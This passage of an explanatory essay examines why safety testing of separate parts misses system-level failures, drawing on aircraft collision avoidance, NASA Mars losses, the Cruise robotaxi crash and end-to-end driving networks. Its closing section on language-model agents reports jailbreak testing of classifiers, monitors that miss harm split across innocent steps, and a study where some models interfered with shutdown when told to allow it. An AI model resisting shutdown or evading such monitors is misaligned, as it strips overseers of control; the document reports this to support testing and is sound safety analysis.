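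Hobbs and colleagues describe one of Auto GCAS's rescues. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His plane fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system took over and levelled the plane less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft (JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). The company gave these figures on 2 December 2026 while announcing a sale to Israel. The system is also on the F-35A, and the US Navy plans to fit it to its F/A-18E/F and EA-18 jets (Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*).

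Lockheed's figures include only successes. Judging the system's reliability also requires knowing how many planes hit the ground with it switched on and how often it took over unnecessarily. Some of the planes counted as saves might also not have crashed without it. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out in an F-16 without the system and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. He woke up after repeated radio calls from another pilot and landed safely, as NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports. But an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little time to wake up, and it seems unlikely that most of the 13 would have survived without the system.

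False activations were a major concern from the start, because fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose. The system's designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to act. In the Arizona dive, the plane was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so waiting another three seconds would have used up roughly all the remaining height.

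Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a monitor for a driverless car. Mountains do not move, so the system can locate them using a stored map, and pulling up is nearly always the right response.

### A monitor with the same blind spot

A monitor that gets its information from the main system's sensors or software can fail along with it. A Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026, before Taiwan had fitted Auto GCAS. A former F-16 instructor warned in NOWnews against blaming the crash on the missing system. Auto GCAS relies on data from the plane's mission computer, he said, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

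In Littlewood and Rushby's formula for monitors, the whole system's dangerous failure rate is at most *M* + *f* × *q*, where *f* is the main system's failure rate and *M* is the rate of failures caused by anything the main system shares with the monitor, such as sensors. Suppose a driverless car without a monitor would cause a crash once in 10,000 hours, and a fifth of those crashes would happen because the perception system missed something. If the monitor uses the same perception system, even a perfect monitor can only reduce the rate to one crash in 50,000 hours.

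In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) try to reduce *M* by giving the safety software its own way of finding obstacles. The main software uses neural networks to find and identify objects. The safety software only has to detect that something is there, which is enough to avoid hitting it. It uses a conventional algorithm that groups laser readings into objects. In earlier work, the researchers had analysed when this algorithm is guaranteed to find an obstacle. When the main software misses an obstacle that threatens the car, the safety software overrides it and reports the mistake so that the main software can correct itself.

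Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a simulator, with Baidu's Apollo driving software as the main system. They report that it behaved safely and predictably within the limits they had calculated. The test shows that an analysable detector can catch some of a neural network's mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often the limits hold on real roads. If both detectors use the same laser scanner, heavy fog may still cause both to fail. Detecting an obstacle is also a separate task from predicting its movement, which Uber's software failed to do in Tempe.

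The separate detector can also cause unnecessary interventions. Bansal and colleagues compare their design with Certified Control, in which the monitor checks the main system's proposed action against sensor data. Certified Control does not intervene when a perception error has no effect on what the car is about to do, whereas their own design may. But Certified Control may intervene when the action is safe if the main system has failed to produce the evidence for it.

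### False alarms

Even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car's main system does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor checks ten commands a second, or 360 million in that time. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car will brake for no reason 360 times for every real emergency, or about once every 28 hours of driving.

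Designers may respond by making the monitor easier to ignore, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking. Littlewood and Rushby describe an example from aviation. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could give a warning, but the plane's warning computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the device always be able to trigger a warning.

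False alarms can also be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the plane really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, so a proof that its software met the specification would not have prevented the reset.

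### Hazards outside the rule, and fallbacks that make things worse

A monitor catches only violations of the rule it checks. A Waymo that passes a stopped school bus may keep a safe distance from every vehicle, so a monitor that checks following distance would not stop it. Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitor's rules from the safety case for the whole system rather than from the specifications of its parts, which often contain the mistake. For the A340, they suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have raised an alarm early in the flight with little risk of false alarms.

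Adding rules makes the monitor more complex, and so does giving it more ways to respond to an emergency. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, point out that simply stopping can be very risky in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. They therefore want a safety supervisor that can choose among several manoeuvres, such as an emergency stop or a move to the side of the road. But pulling over can be worse than stopping, as it was when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. To move over safely, the supervisor has to know where the lanes are and whether another car is coming up alongside.

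Such a supervisor needs many of the capabilities that make the main system hard to verify. Bansal and colleagues say that nobody has yet built a safety controller that can do everything a driverless car needs without largely copying the car's existing software. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) offers a partial solution by showing that checks made while the system is running can replace advance proof that the fallback controller is safe, so the fallback could be a neural network. For a car changing lanes in traffic, though, those checks would still depend on detecting the other vehicles and predicting what their drivers will do.

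## Which failures do tests of the parts miss?

A car can hurt someone even when its detector, planner and monitor all do what their makers specified. Separate tests will not reveal this danger, because each test compares a part with its own specification. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls safety "a system property, not a component property". Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014) singles out this line as her basic insight.

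Whether a command to brake at 8 metres per second squared is safe depends on what is around the car. It may save a pedestrian if the road behind is clear, but cause a crash if a lorry is close behind. An engineer can measure how reliably the brakes carry out the command, but she can't tell from the brakes alone whether the car should have braked. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," Leveson said, according to the trade magazine Control. She blamed the growing complexity of interactions between parts, which software adds to.

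### A spacecraft that switched off its engines

NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it was about to land. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, so that the computer could shut down the engines. When engineers tested the legs, the sensors often gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, which on Mars would happen high above the surface. The software stored any such signal, so when it began acting on touchdown data 40 metres up, it would have registered a landing and shut down the engines.

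At a height of 40 metres, the lander was due to be falling at 13 metres per second. Without engines, Martian gravity would have increased its speed to √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second, nine times the intended landing speed. Spaceflight Now reported the same impact speed, about 50 mph.

Tests of the lander's legs had revealed the false signals, but the software had no requirement to clear them before using the sensor data, according to the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team. A test of the whole lander should have exposed the problem, but a design error had left the sensors wired incorrectly, so the false signals did not reach the software. Engineers did not repeat the test with the correct wiring.

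This is the most probable cause, but it is unproven. The lander sent no data during its descent, and the board that investigated the loss could not rule out other causes, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

The same spacecraft carried two small probes, called Deep Space 2, meant to survive hitting the ground without parachutes. Engineers had run more than 50 impact tests on parts and partly representative hardware, but never on a complete probe like the ones they launched. The JPL Special Review Board's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* concluded that the tests had verified the general approach but not the integrated design. Neither probe made contact after reaching Mars. Nobody knows why, so it is unclear whether testing a complete probe would have prevented the loss.

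### Four kinds of missed failure

Failures that escape tests of the parts mostly fall into four groups, though a single accident can involve several.

| What goes wrong | Example | How engineers could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement is wrong or missing | Nobody required the Mars Polar Lander's software to clear false touchdown signals | Derive each part's requirements from the hazards of the whole system |
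| Two parts rely on different assumptions about what passes between them | NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter used one program that reported thrust in pound-force seconds and another that expected newton-seconds | Connect the parts and compare the values on both sides |
| A part's action changes its later inputs | A car steers using an old reading and overshoots | Run a closed-loop test |
| People or organisations are outside the test | A remote assistant gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus | Include the staff, with a realistic workload |

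NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter ten weeks before the Polar Lander. One program produced thruster data in pound-force seconds and another used the numbers as newton-seconds, so navigators underestimated the effect of the thrusters by a factor of 4.45. Each program could have passed a test in its own units. Waymo's school-bus recall also involved a mismatch between a new prediction method and an older feature that relied on it.

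Feedback can turn a small delay into a large error. Suppose a car checks its position in the lane every half second and moves sideways by 80% of the offset it measures. If the readings are up to date, an offset of 1 metre shrinks to 20 centimetres and then to 4. If each reading is a second old, the car keeps correcting an offset it has already removed. After two seconds it is 1.56 metres off centre on the opposite side, and after four it is 2.15 metres off on the original side. An open-loop test of the perception system would find every reading accurate for the moment the camera took the picture. The steering would also pass a test that used up-to-date readings.

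### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise stood at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off across the junction. On the far side, a woman started crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

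The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise hired a law firm and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with large parts of Exponent's blacked out. Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The table shows what the main functions did.

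| Function | What it did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other | The robotaxi did not slow down for the coming collision |
| Obstacle response | Braked for an object it could not identify, treating it as a possible person | The robotaxi lost only 0.5 mph before it hit her, but then stopped quickly |
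| Collision detection | Worked out the point of impact from the object's last tracked position | It classified a frontal impact as a side impact |
| Collision response | Chose to pull over, its response to a side impact, instead of making an emergency stop | The car prepared to move |
| Stopping place | Checked the car's position against a map with a mislabelled lane edge | It rejected the outermost lane, where the car already was |
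| Fault monitoring | Detected that one rear wheel was out of step with the others | The car stopped before it could drag her further |

Most of these functions followed their rules, but two relied on bad information, and the car moved off because both errors happened together. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used to track objects detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the collision detector placed her at the side of the car. If it had placed her in front, the car would have made an emergency stop. The other error was in the map. If the map had been right, the car would already have been in an acceptable place to pull over and would probably have stayed there.

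Neither error looks especially alarming on its own. Someone checking the map might expect a mislabelled lane edge to make the car drive a few extra feet. A tester who measured how often the collision detector confused front and side impacts would need to know what the car did next to see why the confusion mattered.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) nevertheless called the behaviour a defect and said it affected all 950 copies of the driverless system. The problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Calling it a defect is compatible with Exponent's finding if a "fault" means only a departure from the design. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) calls such problems functional insufficiencies, the term used in ISO 21448.

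More driving probably would not have revealed the problem either. Cruise estimated that it could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so the chance of such a collision over that distance was about 5% to 40%. After the crash, engineers searched old driving data and ran simulations of similar situations for about three weeks, then changed the software so that the car would have stayed still. They could have run such simulations earlier, but only if they had thought of the situation, which Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical" even after it had happened.

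### A correct prediction that left too little room

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman by starting to brake as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The robotaxi sent the braking command about half a second after she landed. Exponent concluded that the collision might still have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

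Koopman looks at an earlier moment, when the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane for the first time. The car had predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. NHTSA had also identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

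She left the lane in time, as predicted, so a test that compared predicted and actual positions would have found no error. But the car had gone faster because of the prediction, which left it less room to stop when she came back.

### The people around the car

Cruise's remote assistants, who worked in Arizona, answered requests from the cars but did not continuously supervise their driving. They connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did.

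No test of the car would have shown how Cruise would respond to the crash. The company first classified it as minor and left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Its driverless cars stayed on the road with the same collision software for three weeks. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused the rest of its driverless fleet two days later.

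The law firm found no proof that Cruise's staff had deliberately misled regulators, but it did not interview the regulators. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the harms they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, including people and companies as well as software. For each command in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe even if every part is working.

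STPA considers four ways a command can be unsafe. This is how they might apply to a robotaxi's command to pull over after a collision.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The car does not give it when it should | The car stays in a fast lane after a minor bump, and a lorry hits it |
| The car gives it when it should not | The car moves with someone underneath |
| The timing or order is wrong | The car moves before a remote assistant has looked |
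| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The car stops halfway across a cycle lane, or keeps going after its wheels meet resistance |

The analysts then ask what could lead the car to give an unsafe command. It might have lost track of a person, misidentified the point of impact or used a faulty map. The command is dangerous however the woman got under the car, so the analysts don't have to imagine a Nissan throwing her into the next lane.

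They can turn the answers into requirements for the parts. For example, after hitting anything that might be a person, the car could be required to stay still until a sensor or a remote assistant confirms that nobody is underneath. A tester could then check the pull-over function against that requirement in a simulator. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) also suggests waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian.

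The table is easier to fill in after the crash. Leveson reports more impressive results from an early use of STPA on the American missile defence system, where analysts found so many ways an interceptor could launch by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. But she is describing a method she invented, and we can't tell from the number of scenarios how many would ever have happened. STPA does not estimate probabilities, and nobody can prove that the analysts have thought of every reason for an unsafe command.

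### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little chance for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions.

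The Cruise robotaxi fits this description. A mislabelled lane edge affected the car's response after it hit a person, and the car paused for only a twentieth of a second between stopping and pulling over. But designers can loosen the coupling. For example, a wait of even half a minute would have given a remote assistant a chance to keep the car stopped.

*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) makes a related case against Perrow's pessimism. Engineers usually cannot predict every way an accident might happen in a complex system, but they can analyse its hazards and prevent whole classes of accident. Lifeboats, for instance, are useful whatever sank the ship. Waiting after a collision would similarly protect a trapped person in situations the designers never considered.

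If the cars waited before pulling over, more of them would block the road. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made its cars pull over immediately because people had complained about stranded robotaxis. No test of the pull-over function could settle this conflict between two aims for the whole system.

### When the more accurate detector is more dangerous

The same problem affects the scores that engineers give to detectors. Suppose a test contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are in the car's path. Detector A misses 500 objects, including one in the path. Detector B misses only 200, but ten of them are in the path. B misses fewer than half as many objects overall, but ten times as many of the ones the car could hit.

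In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) propose scoring a detector by how much its mistakes change the car's plan. They run a planner twice, once with the true list of objects and once with the detector's list. Each run gives probabilities for the car's position at each of the next few moments. If *p* is the probability of a position with the true list and *q* is its probability with the detector's list, the score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all positions and moments. The score is zero if the mistakes don't change the probabilities.

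Suppose, for example, that the planner can only stop or drive on. With the true list, it gives stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses a pedestrian ahead, that probability falls to 10%, and the score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If it misses a parked car and the probability falls only to 88%, the score is about 0.002. Counting missed objects would rate the two mistakes equally.

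Philion and colleagues then looked at scenes where their metric and standard metrics ranked the severity of mistakes differently. People agreed with the new metric 79% of the time. This is encouraging, but it measures people's opinions rather than crash rates. The score also depends on the planner, so if the planner ignores cyclists, a detector can miss them without lowering its score.

In a more direct test, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into a complete simulated driving system and checked which scores best predicted how well the car drove (*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*). A standard score that combines missed objects with errors in position, size and speed did better than average precision, the usual measure. They advised against relying only on planner-centred metrics. It still makes sense to judge mistakes by their consequences,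 but a single planner's reaction may be a poor measure of those consequences.

### Contracts between parts

The best reply to Leveson is that engineers can test parts separately if they also write down what each part needs from the others. They can do this with assume–guarantee contracts, like those Vin and colleagues gave the radar and laser in their braking example. Engineers test each part against its own contract, then check that the contracts are compatible. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) sets out a general theory of such contracts.

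Consider a car that travels at up to 50 km/h and has two parts.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | It is daylight and at least half of the pedestrian is visible | It detects her by the time she is 25 metres away and reports her within 0.3 seconds |
| Braking system | The report arrives when she is at least 20 metres away, and the road allows braking at 8 metres per second squared | The car stops before reaching her |

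At 50 km/h, the car travels 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the report arrives with 20.8 metres left, which meets the braking system's assumption. If the brakes take half a second to act, the car needs 19 metres to stop, so it can also meet the second guarantee. Together, the contracts show that the car will stop for a stationary pedestrian in daylight, on a road with good grip, if at least half of her is visible.

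Suppose the makers install a new detector that misses fewer people but takes 0.5 seconds to report them. It does better on an accuracy test, and the brakes still pass their own test. But the report arrives with only 18.1 metres left, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. Someone comparing the contracts would find the problem by arithmetic, without driving the car.

Contracts can also handle some feedback between parts. The detector may work only if the planner keeps the car below 50 km/h, while the planner may need the detector's reports to choose a safe speed. To avoid circular reasoning, engineers show that both parts meet their guarantees at the start, and that each part meets its guarantee at any later moment if the other did so the moment before.

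Contracts would have exposed the gap behind the Cruise crash if someone had written down that the pull-over function assumed nobody was under the car, because no other part guaranteed that. But engineers can't compare an assumption with another part's guarantee if nobody has thought of it. Contracts are therefore much better at finding mismatches than at finding missing requirements.

### Assumptions that nobody can write down

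It is also hard to state the conditions under which a learned detector will work. In the example, the detector was guaranteed to find any pedestrian at least half visible in daylight. A real network might find thousands of such pedestrians and still miss one in a wheelchair. Its makers could add the assumption that pedestrians are on foot, but they would then have to find the next exception. They could instead assume that each image resembles the training data, but nobody knows exactly how to define "resembles" so that the guarantee always holds.

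A contract could instead guarantee that the detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians. But this percentage depends on which pedestrians the car meets, and the planner affects that by choosing where and how the car drives. A new planner that takes the car past a hospital more often could lower the percentage below 99.9%, even if the detector hasn't changed.

One response is to derive the requirements for a part from the safety of the whole system. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, using an aircraft guidance system with a neural network that interprets camera images. They removed the network from their model and calculated which sequences of network outputs would keep the rest of the system safe. This gives the most permissive requirement that still ensures safety in the model. Engineers can use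 it as a specification for training and testing the network, or to monitor the network in use. However, it doesn't identify the images for which the network will produce the required outputs.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, calculate how wrong a perception system can be while the vehicle stays safe. They learn these limits, or contracts, from a finite set of images. They tested the method on a lane-keeping system for an electric vehicle and a farm robot that follows rows of crops, and reported that the contracts also held up well on new images collected while the systems were running. This result is evidence that the contracts hold for similar images, but it doesn't prove that they hold for every image the camera could produce.

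Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) come closer to writing the missing assumption in *Refining Perception Contracts*. They studied a simulated aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. Their method narrows down the positions and surroundings in which perception is accurate enough for safe flight, and it identified a low sun as a condition that might make the system unsafe. An engineer could change the contract to forbid landings in a low sun, but it would still leave out any hazard that wasn't in the simulator.

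## What can be tested separately in end-to-end networks and language-model agents?

Engineers can write contracts for the parts of a car's driving system only if they have divided it into parts and specified what passes between them. In an end-to-end system, one trained network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. The network may represent a pedestrian somewhere among millions of internal numbers, but nobody has specified where or in what form.

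An engineer can't use the label-switching test that could have exposed the weakness in Uber's tracker on an end-to-end network, because the network has no labels to switch. She also can't test planning by supplying a false list of objects, because the network has neither an object list nor a separate planner. She can still darken the images or hide half of the pedestrian and see what the car does. But if the car brakes too late, she can't tell whether the network detected the pedestrian late or wrongly predicted that he would wait at the kerb.

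### Why some developers want fewer interfaces

In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026), Tesla's head of AI argues for a single network. He says interfaces between parts are "very leaky abstractions", because a perception system cannot pass on every detail and uncertainty that a planner might need. One of his examples is a group of chickens beside the road. Their leg movements indicate whether they are about to cross, but a detector that reports only "bird, 12 metres ahead" discards that information. The engineers of a modular car would have to anticipate the need for it and add a detector for leg movement.

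His other example is a puddle that the car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether a car is coming and how far ahead the road is visible, so separate rules about puddles and lanes are not enough to decide it. He adds that a single network takes a predictable time to respond.

Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, emphasises how easily a single network adapts to new places. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says that journalists rode in a Wayve-driven Nissan in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there. He thinks that adding a rule-based system to a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds". But he says developers can't just add more data and hope the network's mistakes disappear.

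Elluswamy estimates that the network receives the equivalent of two billion tokens, or small pieces of data, and has to produce two numbers, for steering and acceleration. The main difficulty, he says, is that it can easily learn to rely on something that only happened to accompany the right action in training. An engineer testing a separate detector might notice this, but in a whole-car test the car does the right thing as long as the coincidence holds.

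Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, considers the growing reliance on single networks risky. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," he said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). But the disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Waymo also trains its driving system end to end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The article quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that developers "can still have modules and train things end-to-end". During this training, corrections pass back through every module, so each one learns to produce output the next one can use.

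For a tester, how the developers trained the network matters less than whether it has an intermediate output she can check and whether the car uses that output to drive.

### Five designs

Two other companies keep more of the traditional structure. NVIDIA sells driving software that runs a safety-certified perception and planning system alongside an end-to-end one. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes perception, planning and actuation layers that engineers develop independently. The table compares all five designs, based mainly on the companies' own descriptions.

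| Company | Main driving system | What engineers could test separately | Evidence in these descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Three large modules trained together | The list of detected objects; the layer that checks each planned path | Whole-car crash record, but no results for the checking layer |
| Tesla | One network using cameras | Optional outputs such as a 3D view of the surroundings; the simulator; emergency braking | Whole-car collision rates, route tests and demonstrations |
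| Wayve | One network that can use various sensors | A "safety expert sub-system" | No test results |
| Nvidia | Two systems side by side | The certified system; the independent safety checks | Certificates and outside assessments, but no error rates |
| Mobileye | Separate layers and several kinds of sensor | Each layer; each sensor channel; the fixed safety rules | Mathematical results, but no measured rate of joint failures |

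Wayve's entry is the least certain. Understanding AI found the safety subsystem in one of the company's diagrams but found no explanation of what it does. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, refers to a "safety-by-design architecture" without describing it. Wayve has started carrying passengers in London through Uber, with a trained driver supervising, according to IoT Insider.

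### What Waymo's object list leaves out

In Waymo's design, one module combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects. Engineers can test perception by comparing this list with what was really there. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the module also passes on "rich embeddings", long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. These carry details that a hand-designed list would lose.

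A test of the object list therefore covers only part of what the rest of the system receives. The list could be perfect while the embeddings are misleading. The results of fault injection are also harder to interpret. If an engineer deletes a pedestrian from the list and the car still stops, the planner may have detected the pedestrian from the embeddings. That is good for safety, but then she hasn't tested how the planner responds to a missed pedestrian.

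Waymo's monitor is the layer that checks planned paths. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as independent and says it checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws. It also describes the layer as "AI-based", with reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. These methods may help the monitor recognise more kinds of danger than a short formula could, but they make it much less plausible that anyone could prove it has no faults. The 2025 description also shows the main system producing signals for this check, so the two are not fully separate.

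Waymo also has an automated Critic, which looks for bad driving in road and simulator recordings. The company warns that without one, its driving software risks "grading its own homework", but it derives the Critic, the simulator and the driving software from the same underlying model. If that model represents people in wheelchairs poorly, the car may fail to stop for one, the simulator may rarely generate one, and the Critic may not flag the failure. Waymo adapts the three separately and also uses feedback from passengers and human experts, which should reduce this risk. It has not published how often the Critic misses the driving software's mistakes.

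### Looking inside Tesla's network

Tesla's engineers can attach probes to the network, which are extra outputs that show what information it contains. Elluswamy shows one that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and another that explains a turn in words, citing a detour sign. Engineers can score these outputs much as they would a detector. However, to save time, they can remove the probes when the car is driving. A correct output also shows only that the network contains the information, and the steering might depend on something else.

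For closed-loop tests, Tesla trained a second network to simulate what the cameras would record after each action. Elluswamy says the two networks can be "verified independently" because Tesla trains them differently and the simulator receives information the driving network does not. But he says both learn from shared data, so a gap in that data could affect both.

In one demonstration, Tesla recreated a drive in which its software had passed too close to a person walking a dog. The newer software gave them more room. The recreated scene lacked a stop sign from the original drive, but Elluswamy dismissed the omission as unimportant because the test was about the pedestrian. He was probably right, but a network that can learn misleading associations might have been reacting partly to the sign. A tester would have to run the scene with and without the sign to find out.

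Tesla's published numbers are for the whole car, usually with a human driver supervising. Tesla's *Article 39* sets out evidence for exemptions from European rules that Tesla says do not suit a system that learned to drive from examples. Tesla's engineers tested the system over 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to the software. By the 3/*N* rule, the rate of such collisions is below about 3.8 per million miles when an engineer is ready to take over.

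Tesla also reports more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, each involving a feature such as a crosswalk or a traffic light. The car passed over 99% of them. At roundabouts it passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests, failing about 77. None of the 230,000 tests produced a safety-critical event. If the tests were independent, the rate of such events would be below about 1.3 per 100,000 tests. But the tests repeated the same routes, and driving through one roundabout 100 times shows less than driving through 100 different ones.

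In North America, Tesla's cars needed automatic emergency braking 74–84% less often with the software driving than with a person driving. This suggests that the software gets into fewer dangerous situations. Engineers can test the emergency braking system separately, and they can count near misses by how often it activates, except those in which neither it nor the driving software detects the danger.

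Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, lighting or traffic, so drivers may be using the software in easier conditions. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman called an earlier Tesla report, from November 2025, "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis". He objected, among other things, that the average American car in its comparison was more than 12 years old. The European document also compares the software with people driving modern Teslas, and still reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with the software, depending on the type of road.

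### A second system beside the first

Nvidia's design gives engineers a complete conventional system to test separately. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the company pairs its end-to-end model with "independent safety checks", uses certified development processes and has had outside experts assess parts of the system. A certified process is evidence that engineers worked carefully, but it does not show how often the resulting system misses a pedestrian. Nvidia's product pages also don't explain how the car chooses when the end-to-end model and the conventional system disagree, and the software that makes this choice is itself a safety component.

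A majority vote works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but three systems could each draw a lane in a different place, leaving no majority. To handle such disagreements, a 2024 post by Mobileye proposes a primary system that suggests where to drive, a guardian that accepts or rejects the suggestion, and a fallback that the car follows if the guardian rejects it.

The combination gives a wrong answer only if two of the three systems fail. This happens when the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, or when the guardian rejects the primary, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback is wrong. The bound is therefore the same as for the majority vote. If each system fails independently at most once in 10,000 cases, the combination fails at most three times in 100 million. Mobileye states the independence assumption in its slides.

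The guardian is the part most likely to break this assumption, because it has to detect the primary's mistakes. If it accepts a tenth of them instead of one in 10,000, the combination can fail once in 100,000 cases, more than 300 times as often. Testers can measure the guardian's acceptance rate by giving it real mistakes made by the primary. Ordinary driving data is unsuitable for this test because nearly all the suggestions in it are correct.

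### The parts around a language model

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running code or opening a web page, receives the result and chooses again. The model is as hard to divide into parts as an end-to-end driving network. But its actions pass through ordinary software, and engineers can test that software without the model.

| Safety component | What it does | How to test it alone | What the test may miss |
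|---|---|---|---|
| Access permissions | Limit the files, accounts and tools the agent can use | Try forbidden actions from the agent's account | A permitted tool that can do more than its makers realised |
| Network isolation | Keeps the agent off outside networks | Run scripts that try to connect | A route that nobody listed |
| Content classifier | Blocks harmful requests and answers | Score it on labelled examples | New ways of phrasing a request |
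| Activity monitor | Flags or stops suspicious actions | Add known bad actions to recorded activity | Harm spread over many innocent-looking steps |
| Shutdown | Stops the agent and everything it started | Trigger it during a harmless task and time it | Processes running somewhere else |

Testing network isolation is like testing a brake actuator, because a tester can state exactly what it must do and check whether it did. A content classifier is more like a pedestrian detector, since "harmful" is about as hard to define as "pedestrian". In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried 10,000 prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Without classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% when classifiers were used. This result is useful, but it only measures performance on those prompts.

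The agent must also be unable to tamper with the part. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of tasks and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in some runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. That mechanism would have passed a separate test. The remedy is to put the mechanism where the agent can't access it, and then test that restriction.

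### Tests that reached the outside world

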